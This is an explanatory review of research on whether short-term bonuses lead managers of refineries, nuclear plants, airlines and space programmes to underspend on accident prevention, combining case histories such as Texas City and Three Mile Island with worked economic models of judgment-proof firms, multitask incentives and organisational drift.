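# Short-term incentives for managers and underspending on accident prevention in high-hazard organisations

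## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Accidents at refineries, nuclear reactors, airlines and space programmes can kill many people at once. Preventing them requires spending every year on maintenance, training, supervision and spare equipment, and in most years this spending has no visible benefit. Some sociologists who study accidents, including Charles Perrow and Andrew Hopkins, argue that managers in these organisations spend too little on prevention because their employers judge them on results that arrive within a year. Others who have studied the same disasters usually blame the habits and shared beliefs of the people who worked in the organisations.

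*Risky Rewards* (Hopkins and Maslen, 2015), a study of bonuses in hazardous industries, states the claim most plainly. It starts with the oil company BP, which suffered an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and a well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Together the two accidents killed 26 people. The blowout cost BP around $40 billion when the company was worth about $120 billion, and three years later the share price was still down 25%. From the company's point of view, the failure to spend more on prevention looks irrational, "at least in hindsight". But individual managers make the spending decisions, and major accidents are so rare that a manager can underinvest for years without one. The company reviews each manager's profit and loss every year, and may move the manager to another post after a couple of years. Cutting maintenance, supervision and training improves the current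 year's figures, and someone else may be running the plant when an accident happens.

### Terms

A high-hazard organisation, such as a company that runs an oil refinery, is one whose ordinary operations could kill many people or do wide and lasting damage if they failed. A major accident is a rare event with catastrophic loss, such as the Texas City explosion, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

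After that explosion, a panel under James Baker, the former US Secretary of State, highlighted a distinction that runs through most of the later debate. Personal safety means preventing frequent, small-scale injuries such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time, for example by fitting a handrail on a wet staircase. Process safety means preventing major accidents by controlling the hazardous process itself through design, maintenance, training and supervision, for example by checking how far corrosion has thinned a pipe full of hot hydrocarbons. A site can be good at personal safety and terrible at process safety without this showing in the usual statistics, because a badly run plant may go for years without an explosion while its injury rate falls. *Taming Prometheus*, a review of research on safety culture by the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), describes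 how BP's falling injury rate left the company mistakenly confident that it had its process risks under control.

Production pressure is pressure to meet output, schedule or cost targets when these conflict with precautions. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Its crew was overworked and short-handed, and management was pushing hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover.

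Short-termism means giving up larger later benefits to improve results in the current quarter or year. For example, a plant manager might put off replacing a worn valve until January so that December's accounts look better. Short-termism often accompanies production pressure, but either can occur without the other. A ferry crew can be in a hurry even if the owner plans to keep the company for thirty years, and a manager can cut a training budget without hurrying anyone.

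### Four propositions

The claim runs together four statements, and each of them could be true while the next is false:

1. Managers' rewards depend on near-term results.
2. Their organisations underfund prevention.
3. The rewards cause the underfunding.
4. The underfunding causes accidents.

How companies reward managers is the easiest part of the claim to check, because they write down their bonus schemes. According to Hopkins and Maslen, bonuses at all levels of BP depended largely on productivity and cost. The safety component depended largely on injury statistics. Texas City had numerous dangerous gas releases each year, but BP did not count them towards bonuses as a measure of process safety, though it could have.

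Underfunding is harder to show, because "too little" needs a benchmark and a disaster does not provide one. Suppose, for illustration, that a $40 billion blowout has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $40 million a year. A company that refuses to pay $100 million a year to remove the risk is not underspending from its shareholders' point of view, though it will look reckless if the well blows out. The public might reasonably want it to spend the $100 million anyway, if the $40 billion leaves out harm to other people that the company never pays for. So there are at least two benchmarks, the company's and society's. The BP argument implies the stronger claim that managers spent too little even for the company's own good. In practice, nobody has a trustworthy estimate of the yearly probability of such a blowout.

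Even if prevention is underfunded, managers' pay may not be the cause. Reason pointed out that every organisation must divide limited resources between production and protection. The two goals are compatible in the long run but compete in the short run, when production tends to win for two reasons. First, money spent on productivity has a fairly certain result, while the result of money spent on safety is uncertain, at least in the short term, because chance plays a large part in accidents. Second, production figures come quickly and good ones are gratifying, while news about safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often misleading, and may only become compelling after a terrible event. Both reasons would apply even to an owner-manager with no bonus, boss or annual review. To show that rewards cause the underfunding, a researcher therefore needs cases where the rewards differ but the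 hazard is roughly the same.

It is also unclear how the rewards are supposed to work. The journalist Tom Bergin, whom Hopkins and Maslen quote with approval, wrote of the Texas City managers that "every incentive and potential penalty they faced told them not to" act. This suggests that the managers saw the danger and responded to their incentives. Yet Hopkins and Maslen also write that the neglect of process safety at BP was not a conscious choice. Many managers did not know the distinction between process safety and personal safety, or assumed that looking after personal safety took care of both. On this reading, the bonus drew managers' attention to the numbers that counted towards it, and they never saw the risk. Proof that managers sincerely believed their plant was safe would refute Bergin's explanation but not this one.

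There is decent evidence that the causes of accidents often lie upstream of the operators, but it doesn't show whether underfunding is one of them. Reason cites an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 significant events that nuclear plants reported in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes. At least 92% were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8%, and most of the others originated in maintenance or in decisions by management. This is consistent with the claim. But the analysts used categories such as deficient procedures, lack of training, poor planning and weak supervision, and none of these records a shortage of money. Underfunding can lead to a bad procedure, but a well-funded department can also write one.

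### Four rival explanations

Researchers who look at a major accident and ask why nobody prevented it have mostly given one of four answers:

- Calculation: managers knew about the danger, weighed the gain from ignoring it against the likely penalty, and ignored it.
- Culture: through shared routines and beliefs, people came to see a growing risk as normal and never decided to gamble.
- Complexity: failures combined, or materials behaved, in a way that nobody had understood beforehand.
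- Lack of money: the organisation was short of funds, and its managers would have spent more on prevention if they had had it.

Lawyers and regulators tend to assume that decision-makers calculate. Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, discusses the "amoral calculator" model behind this assumption, in which a decision-maker weighs costs and benefits and intentionally does wrong or causes harm as a result. Vaughan notes that the legal control of organisations relies heavily on the deterrent effect of punishment. Deterrence presumes that people calculate, so a bigger fine would not have deterred people who did not know they were taking a risk.

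A single accident will often fit several of these explanations. In April 1988 a Boeing 737 belonging to Aloha Airlines lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. US investigators faulted the airline's maintenance programme, but the airline protested that the aircraft had met all the regulator's requirements. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, puts more weight on the design. Boeing's engineers had divided the skin into small panels to keep any tear small, and they had sound reasons to expect this to work, but they were wrong. Downer calls an accident that follows from a mistaken but well-founded engineering belief an "epistemic accident". A reader who saw only the investigators' verdict could attribute the Aloha accident to skimping on maintenance, but after reading Downer would doubt that a different bonus scheme could have corrected the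 engineers' belief.

Comparisons between organisations have the same problem. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being on a flight with at least one death ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42, although airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews. *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter from Reason's 1997 book, attributes most of the difference to culture, though it says national and company resources play some part. Culture may well explain most of it, but the airlines with the best culture may also be the richest, and the range of risk alone doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

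A shortage of money alone does not seem enough to cause catastrophe. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) compares NASA's space shuttle programme with American air traffic control, both of which were persistently short of government funding. The shuttle programme lost two spacecraft with their crews, while the controllers avoided catastrophe. But these are only two cases, and the shuttle was an experimental vehicle, whereas airliners are a standard product.

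The explanations are also compatible with one another. Silbey complains that the literature promoting safety culture hardly ever mentions power, conflict or the interests of different groups. It seems quite possible that the people who control the budget also have the most influence over what others come to regard as normal. If so, an inquiry that finds "culture" to be the cause should go on to examine incentives.

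### How the argument developed

Downer recounts that the causes of technological disasters were left almost entirely to engineers until the late 1970s. The British sociologist Barry Turner changed that with *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on the reports of public inquiries. His central idea was that disasters incubate. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. Over time, often years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. Eventually an incident combines with the accumulated problems and exposes them, and the disaster follows immediately. After the rescue work, people revise their beliefs.

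Turner sorted the reasons why people miss warning signs into four groups. *Barry Turner* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) describes them in a retrospective on his and Perrow's work. First, people hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or fix on a "decoy", a visible problem that hides a bigger one. Second, information gets lost in complicated situations. Third, breaches of the rules pass without comment because the rules are out of date or unfamiliar. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst. BP's injury rate, nearly thirty years after Turner's work, would be a clear example of a decoy.

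The short-termism argument depends on disasters developing slowly enough that a manager who cuts the maintenance budget can leave before being blamed. Turner's account of incubation fits that timing, though his managers overlook the danger, whereas the short-termism argument assumes that they weigh it. He also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. But he added that powerful groups get to specify which hazards an organisation recognises at all, which leaves some room for the view that managers act from calculation.

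Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack. He seems to have reached this view independently of Turner, and later remarked that Turner's strength was culture while his own concern was structure. Vaughan's 1996 history of the *Challenger* launch introduced the "normalisation of deviance", the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety norm. The official report had pointed to calculating managers, but Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) examined the barriers and safeguards that make major accidents rare, and how organisations defeat them. Hopkins, writing mainly after 2000, returned to the role of money and eventually focused on bonus schemes.

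### What each kind of evidence can test

Accident investigators can often get budgets and internal messages that no academic would ever see, so in a single case they may be able to trace a spending cut to the equipment that failed. But they cannot supply a comparison. In a 1994 article that Bills and colleagues quote, Perrow objected that investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. If fifty refineries cut maintenance and one explodes, only that one is investigated. Hindsight makes this worse, because small faults are everywhere in a working plant, and Downer argues that in a normal accident nothing distinguishes the ones that matter until afterwards.

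Historical ethnography, which uses archives and interviews to reconstruct what people knew and believed at the time, is the best way to tell whether a decision came from deliberate calculation or from the organisation's culture. Each case takes years, so researchers can't study enough of them to learn much about how common either one is. Fieldwork in organisations with good safety records helps to supply the missing evidence on successes, although a few decades without a disaster may reflect good practice or luck. Vaughan considers one of the main gaps in the field to be the lack of comparative work on similar organisations that faced similar constraints but had different outcomes.

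Interviews and bonus documents are direct evidence of what companies reward, but they cannot link a bonus to an explosion. Hopkins and Maslen studied eleven companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals and mining, which they chose to cover a range of arrangements rather than at random. Interviews can also reveal how managers think they respond to a bonus, though few people will volunteer that they put lives at risk for one.

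Unlike investigations, statistical studies include firms where nothing went wrong. But major accidents are too rare to count in useful numbers, so researchers study more frequent events, such as minor incidents or worker injuries. This brings back the Texas City problem, since a study of injuries may reveal nothing about explosions. Results from one industry also may not apply to another. Hopkins and Maslen treat airlines as an exception because they never mistook staff injury rates for a measure of aircraft safety, given that a crash kills hundreds of people and passengers can desert the airline afterwards. If they are right, a study that finds airlines spending sensibly under financial pressure would be weak evidence that refineries do the same.

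Formal models are useful for checking the logic of the claim. They can show whether a manager on annual pay who expects to leave soon would choose to spend less on accident prevention than the owners want, and how far the answer depends on the length of the job or the size of the penalty. They contain no data about accidents, and other methods are needed to find out whether actual plant managers reason this way.

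## Models of why a manager would spend too little

Suppose a company runs a refinery that has a 1 in 200 chance each year of an accident that does $5bn of harm. A programme of extra inspections, training and maintenance would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000, at a cost of $10m a year. The expected harm would fall from $25m a year to $5m, so the benefit to society would be twice the cost. Several economic models explain why the company, or the manager who runs the refinery, might still not fund the programme.

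These are round numbers for illustration. In the simplest version, everyone knows the probabilities, cares only about expected money and does not discount the future, and the risk rises as soon as the programme stops. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

### A company that cannot pay for the accident

Suppose the company has assets of $2bn. A court can hold it liable for $5bn but cannot collect more than the company has. To the owners, the programme removes a yearly 0.4% chance of losing $2bn, which is worth $8m. It costs $10m, so they decline. They would fund it only if the company's assets exceeded $2.5bn.

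Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. Liability does not fully deter such a company. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, models a party that chooses a level of care *x*, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident with loss *L*. Society does best when the party minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a party with assets *y* smaller than *L* can never pay more than *y*, so if it cares only about expected money, it minimises *x + p(x)y*. Under strict liability, where a party is liable for any accident it causes, very poor parties take no care, and care increases with assets.

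The legal rule makes some difference. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the programme removes all of its expected liability, compared with four-fifths under strict liability. For a company with $2.2bn, the programme is worth $11m a year under negligence and $8.8m under strict liability, and only the first figure exceeds its cost. Negligence also gives the stronger incentive in Shavell's model, but a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses the ranking for cases where care costs money and not just effort. The reversal does not appear in a single yes-or-no choice like the refinery's, but the disagreement is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the difference between the rules.

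Shavell also points out that judgment-proof companies run plants that should not exist. Without the programme, the $2bn company expects to pay out $10m a year for accidents. If the refinery earns $12m a year before safety and accident costs, the owners gain $2m a year by running it. But safety and accidents at the refinery cost society at least $15m a year, made up of $10m for the programme and $5m for the remaining expected harm, so society would be $3m a year better off without the refinery.

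This model fits a small operator of a dangerous plant better than it fits BP, which paid for its 2010 blowout and survived. A large group could still make itself judgment-proof by putting each plant in a thinly funded subsidiary, and Shavell mentions making the parent company liable as one remedy. But when a company can pay for its accidents, as BP could, the explanation for underspending probably lies within the company.

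### A manager who will leave

Now suppose the company can pay the full $5bn, so its owners want the programme. Their manager will stay for three years and earns a salary plus 1% of profit. Cutting the programme raises profit by $10m a year, which earns the manager an extra $300,000 over the three years.

The chance of at least one accident in three years is about 0.3% with the programme (1 − 0.999³) and about 1.5% without it (1 − 0.995³), so cutting it adds about 1.2 percentage points. The manager gains on average unless an accident would cost them personally more than about $25m ($300,000 ÷ 0.012), which few plant managers have. The owners save $30m from the cut but take on about $60m of extra expected loss. About 98.5% of managers who make the cut will see no accident and leave with their bonus.

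The result depends on the bonus having a floor. If the manager had to bear 1% of losses as well as receiving 1% of profits, a $5bn accident would cost them $50m and they would keep the programme. But a bonus can only fall to zero, so the manager is in effect judgment-proof for the same reason as Shavell's company.

Tenure has little effect here on the personal loss needed to deter a manager. A manager who stays for one year gains $100,000 and adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, so the loss needed is still $25m. For a ten-year manager it is about $26m, because the gain and the risk both grow with time and their ratio hardly changes. Tenure becomes important when neglect takes time to create danger, which is realistic for many kinds of maintenance. A sound pipe will probably still be sound a month later even if nobody inspects it, because corrosion may take years to thin it. The table gives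 the loss needed to deter each manager if the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 for a while after the cut and then jumps to 1 in 200.

| Delay before the risk rises | Manager who stays 3 years | Manager who stays 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $26m |
| 1 year | $38m | $28m |
| 2 years | $75m | $32m |
| 3 years | No loss is large enough | $36m |

If cutting prevention spending takes three years to raise the risk of an accident, a manager who leaves after three years keeps all of the gain and leaves the risk to a successor. Restoring the spending would also reduce the profit the successor reports. A company can try to correct this incentive by deferring bonuses until the danger period has passed, but only if it knows roughly how long that period is.

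### Pay for what can be measured

It is odd that owners who want the programme would offer a bonus that encourages the manager to cut it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what an employer should do when only some parts of a job can be measured. In one of their examples, a worker produces output and also looks after a machine. A worker paid by the piece may produce more and neglect the machine. A bonus for one task makes people work harder at it, but also draws their attention away from their other tasks.

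Suppose the employer can measure output but not upkeep. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the best bonus rate on output is proportional to

*B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)*

where *B₁* is the value to the employer of a little more attention to output, *B₂* is the value of a little more attention to upkeep, and the ratio *C₁₂ / C₂₂* is the amount of upkeep that each extra unit of attention to output displaces. (The *C* terms describe how the worker's own cost of effort changes as they do more of each task.) If an extra hour on output is worth $100, and it displaces half an hour of upkeep worth $300 an hour, the expression comes to $100 − $150. The best bonus on output is then below zero, even though output is valuable and easy to measure.

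In a version closer to the refinery, an employee produces output and maintains the employer's asset, whose condition nobody can measure. If both tasks are important enough, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom get this result by assuming that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and, up to that point, don't mind how they divide it, so they are willing to divide it as the employer wishes. A refinery manager on a flat salary would gain nothing by cutting the programme.

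The evidence for this theory comes from ordinary business. Burger chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees, who owned the long-term value of the restaurant, kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This fits the theory well, but it involves no major hazards. The theory also describes what a sensible employer would do. If the theory is right, a refinery bonus that depends mainly on output and cost looks like a mistake by the owners, unless they don't bear the full cost of an accident.

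Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable tasks in another. A company could give inspection its own manager, whose pay does not depend on output. Adding accidents to the refinery manager's bonus formula would do much less, because 98.5% of managers who cut the programme and 99.7% of managers who kept it would finish their three years without an accident.

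### Investors who are not fooled

Even without a bonus, the managers of a listed company usually care about its share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that such managers may cut useful spending to inflate profits, even when investors expect it. This contradicts a common argument in economics that concern for the share price should prevent such cuts, because investors will allow for inflated profits and managers will gain nothing.

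In Stein's model, investors use this year's earnings to forecast future earnings because the two usually go together. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's. Investors subtract the amount they expect managers to have added, and their estimate is right on average. But they would subtract the same amount from the earnings of a manager who refused to inflate, and that company's shares would trade for less than they were worth. Every manager therefore inflates, and all the companies are worse off than if none did.

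The size of the effect depends on three quantities: the return *r* that investors require, the share *s* of their holdings that managers expect to sell each year, and the weight *a* that investors put on current earnings when they forecast. Managers will give up as much as

*(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + sa/r)*

dollars of next year's earnings to get one more dollar this year. If they never sell, this is just 1 + *r*, which is the right amount. Suppose instead that *r* is 10%, managers sell a fifth of their shares each year, and investors put a weight of one half on current earnings. The formula gives $2.75, when the right answer is $1.10. If the refinery's neglect took a year to become dangerous, each dollar spent on the programme would save about $2 of expected losses the next year, and these managers would cut it.

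Stein's result applies only to spending that investors cannot see. They can see a new factory, but they can't easily tell money spent on training or inspections from ordinary running costs. So a listed company under pressure might go ahead with a new emergency shutdown system and skimp on the people who test it. The effect is also weaker where current earnings are a poor guide to future earnings, as in a start-up whose product does not exist yet. If *a* is zero, the formula above gives about $1.38, and the manager keeps the programme.

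*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the opposing argument, that even investors who plan to sell next week benefit from a good long-term investment, because the share price rises when the market learns of it. Share prices do tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replies that one would expect this if managers were too cautious, because they would approve only very good projects. He also concedes that short-termism is hard to test for, since accounts best record the spending that managers are least likely to cut. His own evidence is thin. It includes a 1980s survey of about 500 large companies, in which American executives ranked the share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. His model cannot explain underspending at an organisation such as NASA, which has no shares.

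### Drift without a decision

In all the models so far, somebody knows about the danger and trades it against money. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how an organisation could become dangerous without anyone knowingly making that trade. In his model, an organisation operates within three limits: beyond the first it goes out of business, beyond the second its staff have more work than they will put up with, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

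Between these limits, people have a lot of freedom in how they work, and they constantly try small variations. Rasmussen compares this to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But management pushes for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, so the variations that last tend to cost less money or take less effort. The organisation gradually drifts away from the first two limits and towards the third.

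People don't notice when a protection has been defeated because hazardous plants have several layers of protection, and losing one usually has no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe may also depend on what people in other departments have done. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of the Zeebrugge ferry to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. The people who made them were each trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could see how the decisions would combine.

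The refinery could drift in the same way. Suppose ten managers in a row each cut $1m from the programme, and each cut raises the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 2,500, which is too small a change for anyone to detect. After the tenth cut the programme is gone and the yearly chance is 1 in 200, although no manager chose that level of risk.

Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes the case of an Alaska Airlines MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the thread wore out on a nut that held its horizontal tail in position. When the design was new, in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing this part every 300 to 350 flight hours. Alaska's interval was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 the airline switched to greasing it every eight months, or about every 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear grew from 2,500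 hours to about 9,550. According to Dekker, each extension made sense to the people who approved it and broke no rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. Each extension saved a measurable amount of time and money, and each safe landing afterwards made it seem harmless.

Rasmussen claims that court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl show the same drift towards the limit of safe operation under competitive pressure. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem because all four ended in accidents, and organisations that never have one may drift just as much. Chernobyl is also an odd example of competitive pressure because the Soviet state ran the reactor, although state plans can create pressure to cut costs and meet schedules too. The theory does not predict how fast an organisation will drift or how close it is to the limit.

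Drift can explain how incentives cause underspending without assuming that managers weigh the risk of an accident against the cost of preventing it. Rasmussen attributes the pressure to cut costs to a competitive environment that focuses decision-makers on short-term finances and survival. A company that judged its managers less on this year's costs would presumably drift more slowly, even if none of them had thought about the risk.

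### Learning from accidents that do not happen

So far the refinery's manager has known the probabilities. Suppose instead that the manager has cut the programme and thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of an accident is now 1 in 200 or still 1 in 1,000. After three years without an accident, a rational manager would lower the probability of the 1-in-200 case from 50% to 49.7%. It would fall to 49% after ten years without an accident, 40% after a hundred, and 5% after about 730.

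A real manager is likely to learn much more than this from three years without an accident, and to learn the wrong lesson. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, an article on how organisations make decisions, describes a general learning bias in which people repeat what seems to have been rewarded and notice results that arrive soon and close by. The savings from cutting safety spending appear in the manager's own accounts within months, but the extra risk does not appear anywhere.

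*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations try to learn from rare events. They study each event in greater detail and from more points of view, and they simulate experience by considering what nearly happened or could have happened. March and colleagues warn that neither method is guaranteed to produce valid knowledge, and that an organisation also needs its members to agree on an interpretation, which may still be wrong.

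*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of events outside a sample, with error measured relative to the true probability, without assumptions about how such events are distributed. For a refinery, those assumptions might come from engineering knowledge of how pipes fail, or from treating all refineries as similar enough to pool their records. Fifty refineries accumulate 750 years of operation in fifteen years, which is enough to expect almost four accidents at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower rate. But the pooled figure is useful to a manager only if the other refineries are like their own.

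Near misses are the obvious way to enlarge the sample. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study by the risk analysts Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who found that airlines learn from near misses, though not as much as they could. Dekker doubts that studying near misses helps much in organisations that are already very safe. At Alaska Airlines, mechanics greased the part at night through two small panels that were barely big enough for a hand. Nobody reported this as an incident, because they had always done the job that way.

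*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, a 2001 article by the MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, describes a further problem for a manager who keeps the programme. An organisation can raise output at once by working harder and skipping maintenance, but output falls later. If it takes time to improve its equipment and methods instead, output falls first and rises later. For example, a maintenance crew might spend 800 hours a week on repairs and 200 on inspection. If it drops the inspections, it can do a quarter more repairs the next week. Some months later, the faults that inspectors would have caught begin to cause breakdowns, and the crew is too busy with repairs to resume inspecting. The manager who dropped the inspections has improved the figures, and the crew is admired for clearing the breakdowns, but inspectors get no credit for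 preventing them.

*Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) uses a computer simulation in which the rate of incidents depends on how closely people follow the safety rules and how good the rules are. After an incident, managers can enforce the existing rules more strictly, or ask why people broke them and whether they work. Enforcement brings quick results, which reduce the apparent need for the slower inquiry. Production pressure can also hold back learning in the simulation, even when people communicate well, because learning takes time that the schedule does not allow. The simulation can show that an organisation could neglect learning in these ways, but not how many real plants do.

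Like Reason, Karen Marais argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005) that performance and safety conflict mainly in the short term, and she concludes that a longer horizon would ease the conflict. That seems right for a manager who knows the probabilities. A longer horizon helps much less when managers have to learn them from experience, since even among those who cut the refinery's programme for thirty years, 86% would never see an accident.

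### Forces that could align the manager with safety

Many economists would object that these models leave out most of what prevents major accidents at real companies. Reputation, insurance, regulation and the cost of shutdowns all give managers reasons to spend on prevention. These factors change different assumptions in the models, and some have little effect where the incentive to cut prevention spending is strongest.

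The assumption that an accident costs no more than the legal bill leaves out reputation. A company that can pay its debts may also lose customers, staff and permission to build elsewhere, which makes the programme more attractive. But the owners of the $2bn company already lose everything if the accident happens, so damage to its reputation adds nothing to their loss. A manager who earns $1m a year and has fifteen years left to work could lose $15m if an accident ruined their reputation and ended their career. That is substantial, but it is less than $25m and far less than the $75m needed when neglect takes two years to become dangerous.

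If the company insures against the full $5bn loss, its premium reflects all of that loss, not just the $2bn the owners could lose themselves. A fair premium would be $25m a year without the programme and $5m with it, so the company would save $20m by spending $10m. Shavell shows that a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, since much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. The government could make the cover compulsory. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements improve incentives when insurers can observe the care a company takes and weaken them when they cannot. If the insurer can't tell whether the refinery has cut its programme, the premium stays the same and the company saves $10m by cutting without risking anything, whereas without insurance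 it would have its own $2bn at stake. Insurers can check fairly easily that a safety device is in place, but not how well a company trains its operators. The things insurers struggle to observe are much the same as those the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model cannot measure.

Regulation means that a manager can be penalised without an accident, contrary to the model's assumption. Suppose an inspector has a one in five chance each year of noticing that the manager has dropped the programme. The manager gains $100,000 a year from dropping it, so a personal loss of just over $500,000 on being caught is enough to deter the cut, compared with $25m if only an accident brings a penalty. Losing the job might be a large enough loss. This deterrent does not depend on how long the neglect takes to become dangerous, but it does require the regulator to know what a good programme looks like. Rasmussen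 notes that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, which is too slow where the technology changes quickly. At Alaska Airlines, the regulator accepted the longer intervals between wear checks. Shavell adds that safety rules do nothing about plants that should not exist, because a company that obeys the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains.

Neglect can cause costly shutdowns as well as major accidents, so it may lose money even if no major accident happens. Suppose that cutting the programme also adds ten percentage points to the yearly chance of a breakdown that closes the refinery and costs $120m. The expected cost is $12m a year, more than the $10m saved, so a manager paid 1% of profit loses $20,000 a year on average by cutting, and the bonus now discourages neglect. Breakdowns are also frequent enough to learn from, so they may slow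 drift even in an organisation where nobody does this calculation. Some statistical evidence from nuclear plants suggests that costly outages encourage safety. But the cost of shutdowns helps prevent disasters only where the same maintenance prevents both. A refinery can run profitably for years with a backup pump or a relief valve that would fail in an emergency.

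## Perrow's theory of power and the field studies that dispute it

Even with its prevention programme, the refinery in the earlier example had a small chance of a major accident. Perrow is best known for his theory that some technologies will have accidents even if conscientious people run them.

Perrow also had a less famous theory about power that is more relevant here. He argued that the people who decide to build dangerous systems profit from them and seldom get hurt when the systems fail, so they have little reason to pay for safety. This theory predicts underspending, but an accident that nobody could have prevented is not evidence of underspending.

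### Three Mile Island

Both ideas grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course text on Perrow's 1984 book, describes the sequence. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified water for the turbine. This probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps, and the reactor lost its normal cooling. Emergency pumps started, but someone had closed the valves on their pipes during maintenance two days earlier, so no water got through. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. They found the closed valves eight minutes later.

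Meanwhile the reactor had shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel goes on producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops. The pressure rose and a relief valve opened. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped for 140 minutes, until about a third of it was gone. Other pumps began forcing cold water into the reactor, but the operators cut the flow back. They were following procedures meant to keep a tank that absorbed pressure shocks from filling up with water. Much of the core melted.

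The pump failure, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light all contributed to the accident within its first thirteen seconds. Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning one caused by several failures interacting in a way nobody foresaw, in a complex system with little slack. Roberto (2008), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, defines the two conditions behind it. A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect one another in ways that people do not expect and cannot easily see. On an assembly line, a broken machine visibly holds up the next station, but in a nuclear plant one fault can have several effects in different places. A system is tightly coupled if its processes cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, and it has one main way to reach its goal and very little slack. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so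 a mistake in the admissions office does not immediately affect the chemistry laboratory.

Complexity is hard to manage because engineers can test every component of a plant but not every combination. A plant with 1,000 components has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and each backup engineers add creates another 1,000 pairs. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, therefore distrusted the usual remedy of more warnings and safeguards. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. If Perrow was right about safeguards, the amount a company spends on prevention is a poor guide to how safe it is.

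Three Mile Island is a weak test of whether good management could have prevented the accident, because the plant does not seem to have been well managed. In a later article, also called *Normal Accidents*, Perrow conceded that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he thought that trying harder would not have been enough. He may be right, but a more careful company might have noticed the closed valves, or fitted a light that showed the relief valve's actual position. To test the theory, researchers needed to study organisations that did try hard.

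### Who pays for a bad design

Human-factors engineers try to fit machines to the people who operate them, and they look for faults such as misleading indicator lights. In *Organizational Context of Human Factors*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Perrow (1982) asked why designers so often ignored these engineers. Many of the faults seemed cheap to avoid. Studies of nuclear control rooms and naval ships had found identical neighbouring systems with different control panels, and key safety devices that operators could hardly reach.

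Perrow attributed bad designs to what top managers rewarded, not to ignorance or laziness among designers. Top managers had little reason to reward designs that were easy to operate. Operators had to work with a bad design, but the engineer would probably never hear about it, and executives would hear "only faintly", perhaps after they had awarded the next contract. Everyone else would dismiss the operators' complaints as self-serving. Speed, power and the latest equipment were also easier to sell than simple maintenance.

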